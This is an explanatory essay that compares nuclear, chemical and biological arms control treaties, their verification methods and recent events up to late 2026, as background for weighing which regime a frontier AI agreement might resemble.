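# Nuclear, chemical and biological arms control compared, and which of them frontier AI resembles

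## Three kinds of weapon, and the treaties that limit them

Arms control limits weapons through agreements between states. An agreement may cap the number of weapons each side has, ban a kind of weapon outright, or forbid states that lack a weapon from acquiring it. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding launchers for long-range missiles. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, known together as weapons of mass destruction, are subject to very different rules. Washington and Moscow capped their nuclear arsenals through treaties with each other, while a separate, near-universal treaty bars most other states from building nuclear weapons and opens their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors. Nearly every state has renounced both chemical and biological weapons and accepts visits from international chemical weapons inspectors, but no inspectorate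 exists for biological weapons.

### What the weapons need

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and raising that share to weapon grade takes halls full of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a separate plant has to extract it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. A bomb also takes skilled design and engineering, but the main obstacle is getting the material, and the plants that produce it are expensive and hard to hide. Iran nevertheless kept part of its nuclear programme secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies written with AI agreements in mind.

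Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances that come from ordinary industrial chemistry. Chlorine, which German troops released at Ypres in 1915, also purifies drinking water. Nerve agents such as sarin are harder to make and far more dangerous to handle, but they belong to the same family of compounds as many pesticides. To fight with such agents, an army needs tonnes of them and shells or bombs to carry them, so a serious programme tends to leave behind filling plants and storage depots.

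Biological weapons use living organisms, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax, or the toxins that organisms produce. Most of these agents occur in nature. Because bacteria and viruses multiply, a small sample can be grown into a stockpile, using laboratories and fermentation vessels similar to those that make vaccines. Turning a culture into a weapon that spreads predictably is much harder than growing it, but no step depends on a scarce material that an outsider could count.

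All three technologies are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a centrifuge plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. A treaty can deal with this by defining what it bans by its purpose, though a purpose is harder to inspect than a substance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any chemical that a state intends for weapons counts as a chemical weapon, even if it is on none of the treaty's lists, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

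### How states check on one another

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this when, for example, it compares a country's uranium records with what inspectors measure in its plants. The agency calls its whole system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards". It cannot punish a breach, but its board can refer one to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

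Much of the evidence starts with the parties themselves. A declaration is a party's formal statement of the weapons, materials or facilities it has. For example, eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility, as when American officers went to a Russian missile base to count the warheads on a missile. National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it uses to check another state's compliance from outside that state's territory. In the 1970s each superpower counted the other's missile silos in satellite photographs. Satellite photography requires no permission to enter a site, but it shows only what is visible from above, not what is under a missile's nose cone or inside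 a fermenter.

A declaration can also be false or incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by the following year the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). Assad fell in December 2024, and in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

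Many arms control agreements provide for much less than this. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 by their level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. At the next level, states report but nobody checks the reports. Below that, parties can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight. The proportions are rough, since the analysis came out of a two-day research event and counts each agreement once, regardless of its importance. The analysis also places the missile talks of the 1970s in the age of independent inspection, although the 1972 agreement provided for no inspectors.

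### Holders, capable actors and parties

Writers on arms control cause confusion by using "few" and "many" to count three different things: holders, capable actors and parties. A holder is a state that has the weapon. A capable actor is a state or firm that could build the weapon, whether or not it has. A party is a state that has legally bound itself to a treaty.

Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Their arsenals vary widely in size. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives more than 5,000 warheads each for Russia and the United States and more than 600 for China. More states could build nuclear weapons than have them. Japan, for example, has no bomb but has an enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium. The number of such states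 depends on how many years of preparation one allows, and there is no agreed figure.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, most of which neither have nuclear weapons nor are close to acquiring them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is still counted among the 191. The treaty therefore leaves four of the nine nuclear-armed states outside its limits, whereas a treaty between just two parties can cover most of the world's warheads.

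The gap between the number of states that held a weapon and the number that could have built it is widest for chemical weapons. Only eight states ever declared a stockpile, yet any country with a sizeable chemical industry could have built one. Nobody has an exact number for the capable states. NDTV's *Where did the OPCW come from?* reports that by 2013 OPCW inspectors had worked in 86 countries, while 13 member states had declared plants for producing chemical weapons. The 86 gives an order of magnitude at best, because an inspection does not prove that a country could make nerve agent, and inspectors had not reached every country with a relevant industry. Even so, chemical weapons had few declared holders and very many capable states, so anyone who argues that their ban succeeded because "few" states were involved has to specify which count they mean.

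No state today admits to holding biological weapons, but that is weak evidence that none does. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept developing the weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues treat this as the convention's great failure. The states capable of making biological weapons include at least those with the equipment and staff to produce vaccines on an industrial scale, though fewer of them could make a weapon that an army would trust. According to the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2026), the small office that serves the treaty's meetings, the convention has 189 parties, and four more states have signed but not ratified it.

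### The main treaties

The strategic treaties in the table below concern the long-range nuclear arms that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) could use to strike each other's homeland. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. SALT I consisted of one agreement on offensive missiles and another, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, on defences against them.

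| Treaty | Year | Parties | What it limits or bans | Who inspects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Signed and in force 1972 | 2 | Freezes the number of launchers for long-range missiles; caps missile defences | Nobody on site; each side relies on national technical means | Missile freeze lapsed in 1977; United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| START I | Signed 1991, in force 1994 | 2 at signature, 5 after the Soviet Union broke up | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers per side, under the treaty's counting rules | Each side's own inspectors, plus national technical means | Expired in 2009 |
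| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | 2 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side | Each side's own inspectors (no visits after early 2020), plus national technical means | Expired in February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Opened 1968, in force 1970 | 191 | Forbids all parties but five to acquire nuclear weapons; commits the five to pursue disarmament | IAEA, in the states without nuclear weapons | In force |
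| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Opened 1993, in force 1997 | 193 | Bans all chemical weapons and requires their destruction | OPCW | In force; destruction of declared stockpiles complete since July 2023 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Opened 1972, in force 1975 | 189 | Bans developing, producing, acquiring and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons | Nobody | In force |

All three strategic treaties are no longer in force. New START's end left the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast episode recorded the week the treaty ended. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced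 a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). President Trump wants China inside any successor to New START. China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its arsenal, and it has less reason to accept one now because it has far fewer warheads than the other two. President Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen did make one small change, omitting China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first.

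The NPT remains in force but is under strain. Its parties review it at a conference roughly every five years, and the one that closed in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called this third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty still binds its parties without a final document, so his judgement concerns its credibility. A withdrawal would damage the treaty more directly. Iranian members of parliament debated leaving in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

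A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical weapon in the declared stockpiles, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. The OPCW still has to monitor industry, investigate allegations of use and deal with weapons that governments hid. Koblentz warns that the United States has put part of this work at risk by halting funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Parties to the BWC have few options when they suspect one another of violating it. They must consult, and a party can complain to the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto. The Council has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

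### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download and run. Companies as well as governments have frontier AI, so the earlier terms "holder" and "capable actor" include firms here. A holder of frontier AI is a state or firm that has a frontier model, and a capable actor is a state or firm that could build one.

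People who propose treaties on AI can borrow from all three weapons regimes, and the choice matters. Wasil and colleagues conclude from their cases that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation. Wan and colleagues, who write about autonomous weapons and not about frontier models in general, fear that military AI will end up like biological weapons, with signed treaties and voluntary reports but no checks. How reasonable either view is for frontier AI depends on why the weapons regimes turned out as they did.

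One possible reason the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes differ is the number of actors whose consent each treaty needed. Another is dual use, which affects how well an inspector can tell a weapons programme from a civilian industry. Neither fits the timing very well. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, yet the physics of warheads and the chemistry of nerve agents hardly changed between those decades. They attribute the 1990s agreements to "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", but they also write that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating, which sounds more like fear than trust. Politics is therefore a third candidate. Which of the three made the regimes differ, and which does frontier AI share?

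## The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces by treaty. They were the two largest holders of nuclear weapons. No other state took part in the talks, and no international agency checked compliance. Up to START I, each treaty that came into force let the two sides see more of each other's weapons than the one before.

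### Counting launchers from orbit

By the late 1960s each government could photograph the other's territory from space. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, and in 1964 it had rejected an American proposal for a missile freeze that depended on them. American officials therefore spent years looking for limits they could check without sending inspectors to the Soviet Union, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of talks.

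The agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers, meaning silos in the ground and launch tubes on submarines. Satellites can photograph a silo during the months it takes to dig, whereas a warhead fits in the back of a lorry. Warheads destroy cities, but the negotiators limited launchers because they could count them. Both sides were then learning to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a separate target, and over the following years they added thousands of warheads without breaking the freeze.

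The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, on the reasoning that if one side built effective defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them. After a 1974 amendment, each side could defend a single area with up to 100 interceptor launchers. The treaty banned space-based, sea-based, air-based and mobile land-based systems, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

Article XII of the treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, allows each party to monitor the other by national technical means. Neither may interfere with the other's satellites, for example by dazzling them, or deliberately conceal things from them. An exception allows each side to continue its existing construction and overhaul practices, but its scope was open to dispute. American crews put shelters over missile silos while they worked on them, the Soviet Union complained,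 and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

Complaints like this one went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of American and Soviet officials set up under Article XIII. It had no chairman from a neutral country and no power to issue rulings. According to an account in Russian Life (2008), every Soviet activity that the United States questioned under SALT I either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation. The ABM Treaty's full history is less clean. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The commission could not make Moscow accept this evidence. Moscow insisted for six years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it.

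The treaty ended by lawful withdrawal. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left six months later.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Treaties of the 1980s and 1990s went further, requiring both sides to share data on their forces, notify each other of changes and admit inspectors to confirm the data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains. This became possible because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet leadership in 1985, was willing to let inspectors in, not because the missiles had become easier to inspect since 1972.

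Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. A total ban is easier to check than a cap because a single missile proves a breach, whereas under a cap an inspector who finds one also has to know how many others there are.

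The hard part was telling banned missiles from permitted ones. The Soviet Union had assembled its banned SS-20 at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the same plant still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a longer range. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20. American monitors therefore lived beside the plant and checked what came out of its gate. They could measure large containers and look inside some of them. Soviet monitors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah.

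The INF Treaty provided for inspections only until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect. Washington withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, could build unlimited numbers of the missiles the treaty banned.

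START I, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, applied the same methods to long-range forces. It came into force only in 1994, after three other former Soviet republics with missiles on their soil had joined. The treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so fifty missiles of a ten-warhead type counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried fewer. Inspectors had to make sure that none carried more. They could look at the front end of ten missiles a year, at most two at any one base, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After a military exercise, they could also visit up to 40 per cent of the bases involved to check that mobile launchers had returned.

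This access required a lot of administration. START I's inspection protocol limited each side's list of approved inspectors to 400 names and required them to arrive on designated aircraft. A separate list covered the monitors stationed at factory gates.

A short 2002 treaty set a limit of 2,200 deployed warheads, but it had no inspections of its own and relied on those under START I, which expired in December 2009.

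### Counting a force under New START

President Barack Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It came into force on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to get below three limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) restates them:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
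- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not.

A missile counts as deployed when it sits in a launcher. The third limit covers empty silos and empty submarine tubes, which a side could otherwise fill at short notice.

New START replaced START I's fixed warhead numbers for missiles with a count of the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on them. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that carries one warhead down through the atmosphere. Neither side keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. Counting by capacity would have given 20 for a single American B-52. The negotiators settled on one warhead per deployed bomber.

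To illustrate the rules, suppose a country has 12 silos, two submarines with 16 tubes each, six bombers and a storage depot.

| What the country has | Deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | Deployed warheads (limit 1,550) | Launchers and bombers in all (limit 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 silos: six hold a missile with one warhead, four hold a missile with three, two are empty | 10 | 18 | 12 |
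| Submarine in service: 14 tubes hold a missile with four warheads, two are empty | 14 | 56 | 16 |
| Submarine in long-term maintenance: 16 empty tubes | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Six bombers, one of them at a repair plant; each can carry 16 cruise missiles | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Depot with 20 spare missiles and 100 warheads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 79 | 50 |

The country would declare 79 deployed warheads. If it fully loaded its five available bombers, it could deliver 154, and it has another 100 in the depot. New START's limit of 1,550 applied only to warheads counted as deployed, so Russia and the United States could each comply and still own more than 5,000.

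The total can also change when nobody has built or destroyed anything. If the submarine in service goes in for a long refit and its crew unload the missiles, the count drops by 56. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the two countries' actual combined total of deployed warheads rose by 205 between March and September 2020, as launchers went into and out of maintenance.

Differences in counting rules also complicate comparisons with earlier treaties. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads at 74 per cent below START I's limit of 6,000. But part of that fall comes from the change in rules, because START I assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on each missile.

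### Data, notices and visits

For verification, New START required each side to declare its totals twice a year, broken down by base, and to notify the other of changes in between, such as a missile moving from its silo to a storage depot. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, so an inspector who found a number at a base could check whether the data placed that missile or bomber there. The parties could also agree each year to exchange telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test, for an equal number of launches.

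Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were Type Two inspections, at places with non-deployed weapons, such as depots and repair plants. On a Type One visit to a missile base, the hosts first declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so that the inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles, which were covered to hide their design.

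Inspecting one missile per visit gives a small sample, which is good at exposing large-scale cheating but poor at exposing a little. Suppose a country secretly adds a warhead to one missile in four. If inspectors pick ten missiles a year at random, the chance that they miss every overloaded one is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent, so they have a 94 per cent chance of catching the cheating within a year. If only one missile in twenty is overloaded, their chance drops to 40 per cent. These odds are only illustrative, because real inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile, but the general pattern holds.

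New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, but they could cover about as much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each Type One inspection combined two of START I's four types, a check of the base's data and a count of warheads. The ten Type One inspections therefore equalled 20 of the old ones, and the eight others brought the total to 28. There was also less to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 sites in Russia under New START, against 70 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I. Both organisations supported the treaty, but the arithmetic is sound. One real loss was the monitoring of the missile factory at Votkinsk, which Russia had come to resent because the United States no longer had a working missile factory subject to the same monitoring. Russia instead promised to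 give notice before new missiles left the plant.

Both governments appear to have used every inspection New START allowed them in each full year before the pandemic halted visits in 2020. Each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's 2012 fact sheet *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By the spring of 2020 they had made 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, or about six notifications a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The inspection total equals nine full years at 36 a year, plus four made in 2020 before the halt. Notifications continued after the inspections stopped, and SIPRI gives a total of 21,293 for the treaty's first ten years.

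### What a treaty between two made possible

Washington and Moscow did not begin with equal limits, though these are an obvious settlement between only two parties. The freeze of 1972 left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. Washington accepted this because it had more bombers and warheads, neither of which the freeze covered. Congress disliked the result and asked for equality in any later treaty, and from 1974 onwards the negotiators worked with equal ceilings. These did not constrain both sides equally. In March 2022 Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, far below the limit of 700. The United States had declared 675 in September 2020. Russia was constrained instead by the limit on warheads, of which it had 1,474.

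Inspections were just as symmetrical. In February 2012 an American team landed in Moscow as a Russian team arrived in the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, told reporters that if the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A side that made a visit difficult could expect the same treatment within days. Each side also showed its bases only to a rival that was showing its own, which is easier for a general staff to accept than opening them to an agency with inspectors from dozens of countries.

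The two governments therefore did without an equivalent of the IAEA and its safeguards. Under New START they met in a Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's version of the 1972 body. It had to hold at least two sessions a year unless both governments agreed otherwise. No outsider could rule on whether either government was in breach. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States called the suspension legally invalid, Russia disagreed, and the dispute went unresolved. Washington proposed an emergency session of the commission that March, but Moscow refused, and the treaty provided no other body to turn to.

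When Russia stopped sending data and notifications, the United States retaliated by withholding its own, along with telemetry, and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The U.S. State Department (2023) described these countermeasures as proportionate and reversible. The United States kept sending the launch notices required by two older agreements of 1988 and 1989, since those help prevent a war by mistake. Withholding data under a two-party treaty deprives only the offender, whereas in a treaty with 190 parties the innocent ones would lose it too. The retaliation did not bring Russia back, however. The threat of losing information about the other side's forces works only on a government that still wants that information.

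### From the halt of 2020 to the lapse of 2026

In the spring of 2020 the two sides agreed to suspend inspections until 1 May because of Covid-19, and they postponed a meeting of the commission due that March, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 14*. The inspections never resumed. Early in 2021 the presidents extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and that August it refused an American request to restart inspections, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling.

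President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He argued that the United States could not seek Russia's defeat in Ukraine and still expect to inspect Russian nuclear bases. Within days, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, urged the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, to reverse the decision when they were both in New Delhi, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia kept the suspension in place but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

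The two years that followed best show what the inspections had been worth, because the United States now had to judge Russian compliance mostly from satellites and intelligence. In its report on 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded 1,550 warheads for part of the year, but could not tell. Russia had declared 1,549 in its last declaration, in September 2022, so reloading a single submarine would have put it over the limit. The department said inspections would have supplied information that satellites could not, though it did not claim they would have removed all doubt. It called the matter a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's breaches threatened American national security. The complaint is more believable because the United States had every reason to complain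 about Russia and still alleged only a possible small excess.

The United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines to get under the limits. Russia, for its part, had complained for years that it could not confirm the change was permanent, and the complaint may have been justified. In their podcast on the treaty's end, Lewis and Stein describe the method as fairly reversible, with no sign that the tubes had been filled with concrete.

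In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein point out that this would have kept the numerical limits without the verification or the definitions that told each side what to count. They argue that without an agreed definition of a deployed weapon, each government can decide for itself what falls under the limit. This is a practical worry because both countries have warheads in storage and missiles with room for them, and a submarine can leave port carrying more warheads than it arrived with.

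New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Donald Trump had rejected Putin's offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball. This is hard to reconcile with the reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, though Washington may have refused a formal agreement but accepted an informal one. The six months ended without a treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant then reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two sides were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

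### The problem of a third large holder

For decades China had so few warheads that Washington and Moscow could ignore it when they set their own limits. It now has an estimated 620, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 by 2030.

This undermines the equal ceiling, because American planners who want to deter Russia and China at once may ask for a force that matches both together. Russian planners can make the same demand about the United States and whichever state they think might join it. Suppose *a*, *r* and *c* are the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese forces. If the United States insists on *a* ≥ *r* + *c* and Russia insists on *r* ≥ *a* + *c*, adding the two inequalities gives *a* + *r* ≥ *a* + *r* + 2*c*, which is true only if *c* is zero. Three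 nuclear-armed states therefore cannot each match the other two combined.

The sum shows that one kind of demand cannot be met, but no state has to make it. A country deters an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker, and China relied on a few hundred or fewer for half a century. On this view, the United States could sign a new treaty with Russia and still deter China. Kimball takes a similar position, calling for Washington and Moscow to resume talks on a successor to New START while all five of the NPT's recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. For now, the United States has given up the limits on Russia, which has more than 5,000 warheads, without gaining any on China, which has 620.

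Beijing argues that its arsenal is too small to belong in the same negotiation, and it refused to join a new accord when the first Trump administration asked in 2020. The argument serves China's interests, but the alternatives are unattractive to it whatever its motives. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would not restrain China and would permit it to build more, while a ceiling near its present size would commit it by treaty to an inferior arsenal. Japan accepted a similar limit in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed it three tonnes of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and it renounced the treaty twelve years later.

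Inspection would also be riskier for China than for the United States or Russia. A state with thousands of warheads can reveal where its missiles are and still expect many to survive an attack, while a state with a few hundred relies more on secrecy. A treaty might also need more than three parties. When Putin suspended New START, he brought up the arsenals of Britain and France, American allies with a few hundred warheads each. If China has to take part because of its 620 warheads, Russia can ask why Britain and France should be left out.

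### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Nuclear weapons were on the agenda when Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Neither is new. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a scathing commentary, points out that Reagan and Gorbachev issued the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. It also appears in the preamble to START I, but that treaty went on to set a limit of 6,000 warheads and grant a right of inspection. The United States, China and Russia repeated the sentence with Britain and France in January 2022, and the five added that they wanted progress towards disarmament, which the Shenzhen text leaves out.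 They have also held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010. Kimball, who has campaigned for arms control for decades and judges summits by what they cut, calls the new promise useful but "woefully insufficient".

The leaders did not agree to any limits on warheads or missiles, even an informal return to New START's ceilings, or to data exchanges or inspections. They announced no arms control negotiations and set no date for the dialogue to begin, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the meeting, Trump spoke of exploring arms reductions and called them "a very hard thing to do". Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

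## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections of civilian nuclear plants

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited weapons the two already had. The NPT is meant to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so it imposes different duties on countries that have them and countries that don't.

### The bargain of 1968

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, so no other country can qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

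The five recognised holders promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them. All other parties promise not to acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material to show they are keeping that promise. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries with the technology to share it. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline and no number of warheads. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

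The inspections are also unequal. A country such as Japan or Brazil has to account for all its nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five recognised holders volunteer some of their plants for safeguards and may later withdraw material from safeguards, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspectors only for particular plants and materials.

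### Collusion and concessions

The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the treaty together. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, their delegations in Geneva presented identical drafts. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the two superpowers colluded to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Each had already seen an ally build its own bomb. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later, and China tested one in 1964, as its alliance with Moscow was collapsing.

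Either superpower could have put pressure on its own allies without an agreement, but it would have carried the burden alone and risked losing ground to a rival that applied no pressure. By acting together, they shared the burden and kept each other from taking advantage, according to the summary of the argument in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). Even two superpowers could not coerce a hundred governments, so Coe and Vaynman think the treaty needed both a cartel to coerce a few countries and a bargain that most would accept willingly. The cartel also made the bargain more attractive, since a government gives up the bomb more readily if it expects someone to stop its neighbours from building one.

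Coe and Vaynman support this with the record of the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, thinks they give too much weight to France and China. He argues that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear strength, so both wanted to settle the status quo in Europe, and that Moscow was mainly worried about a West German bomb. His account gives the superpowers a different motive but still has them working together. A bigger problem for the theory is that enforcement gave way when other interests mattered more. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan later got the bomb.

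Other countries won changes to the drafts. The superpowers had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but settled for 25 years followed by a vote on extending it. They also accepted stronger language on civilian nuclear energy and a separate article on disarmament, which their 1967 drafts had mentioned only in the preamble. Gibbons (2021) describes the disarmament article as a "watered down" answer to demands for a real commitment. The concessions on energy and duration mattered more, although the parties gave up the time limit in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

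More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons and nine have them, according to *Durable Institution Under Fire*, a study of how the treaty is faring as power spreads to more states. These numbers don't show how many countries the treaty stopped, because some governments would have given up anyway over the cost, and others, such as West Germany's, had American protection. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but they acknowledge that earlier studies found otherwise.

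### From declaration to inspection

Under safeguards, a government first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how each plant that handles it is laid out. It also has to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The agency uses each plant's layout to divide it into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps a ledger of the nuclear material in each area, and the government sends the IAEA reports based on these ledgers.

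Next comes material accounting. At least once a year, in most cases, the operator takes stock and compares the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 360 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for. At a power reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, the figure should be zero, and anything else means a mistake or missing fuel. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, some difference is normal, because no instrument is exact and material sticks to the inside of pipes.

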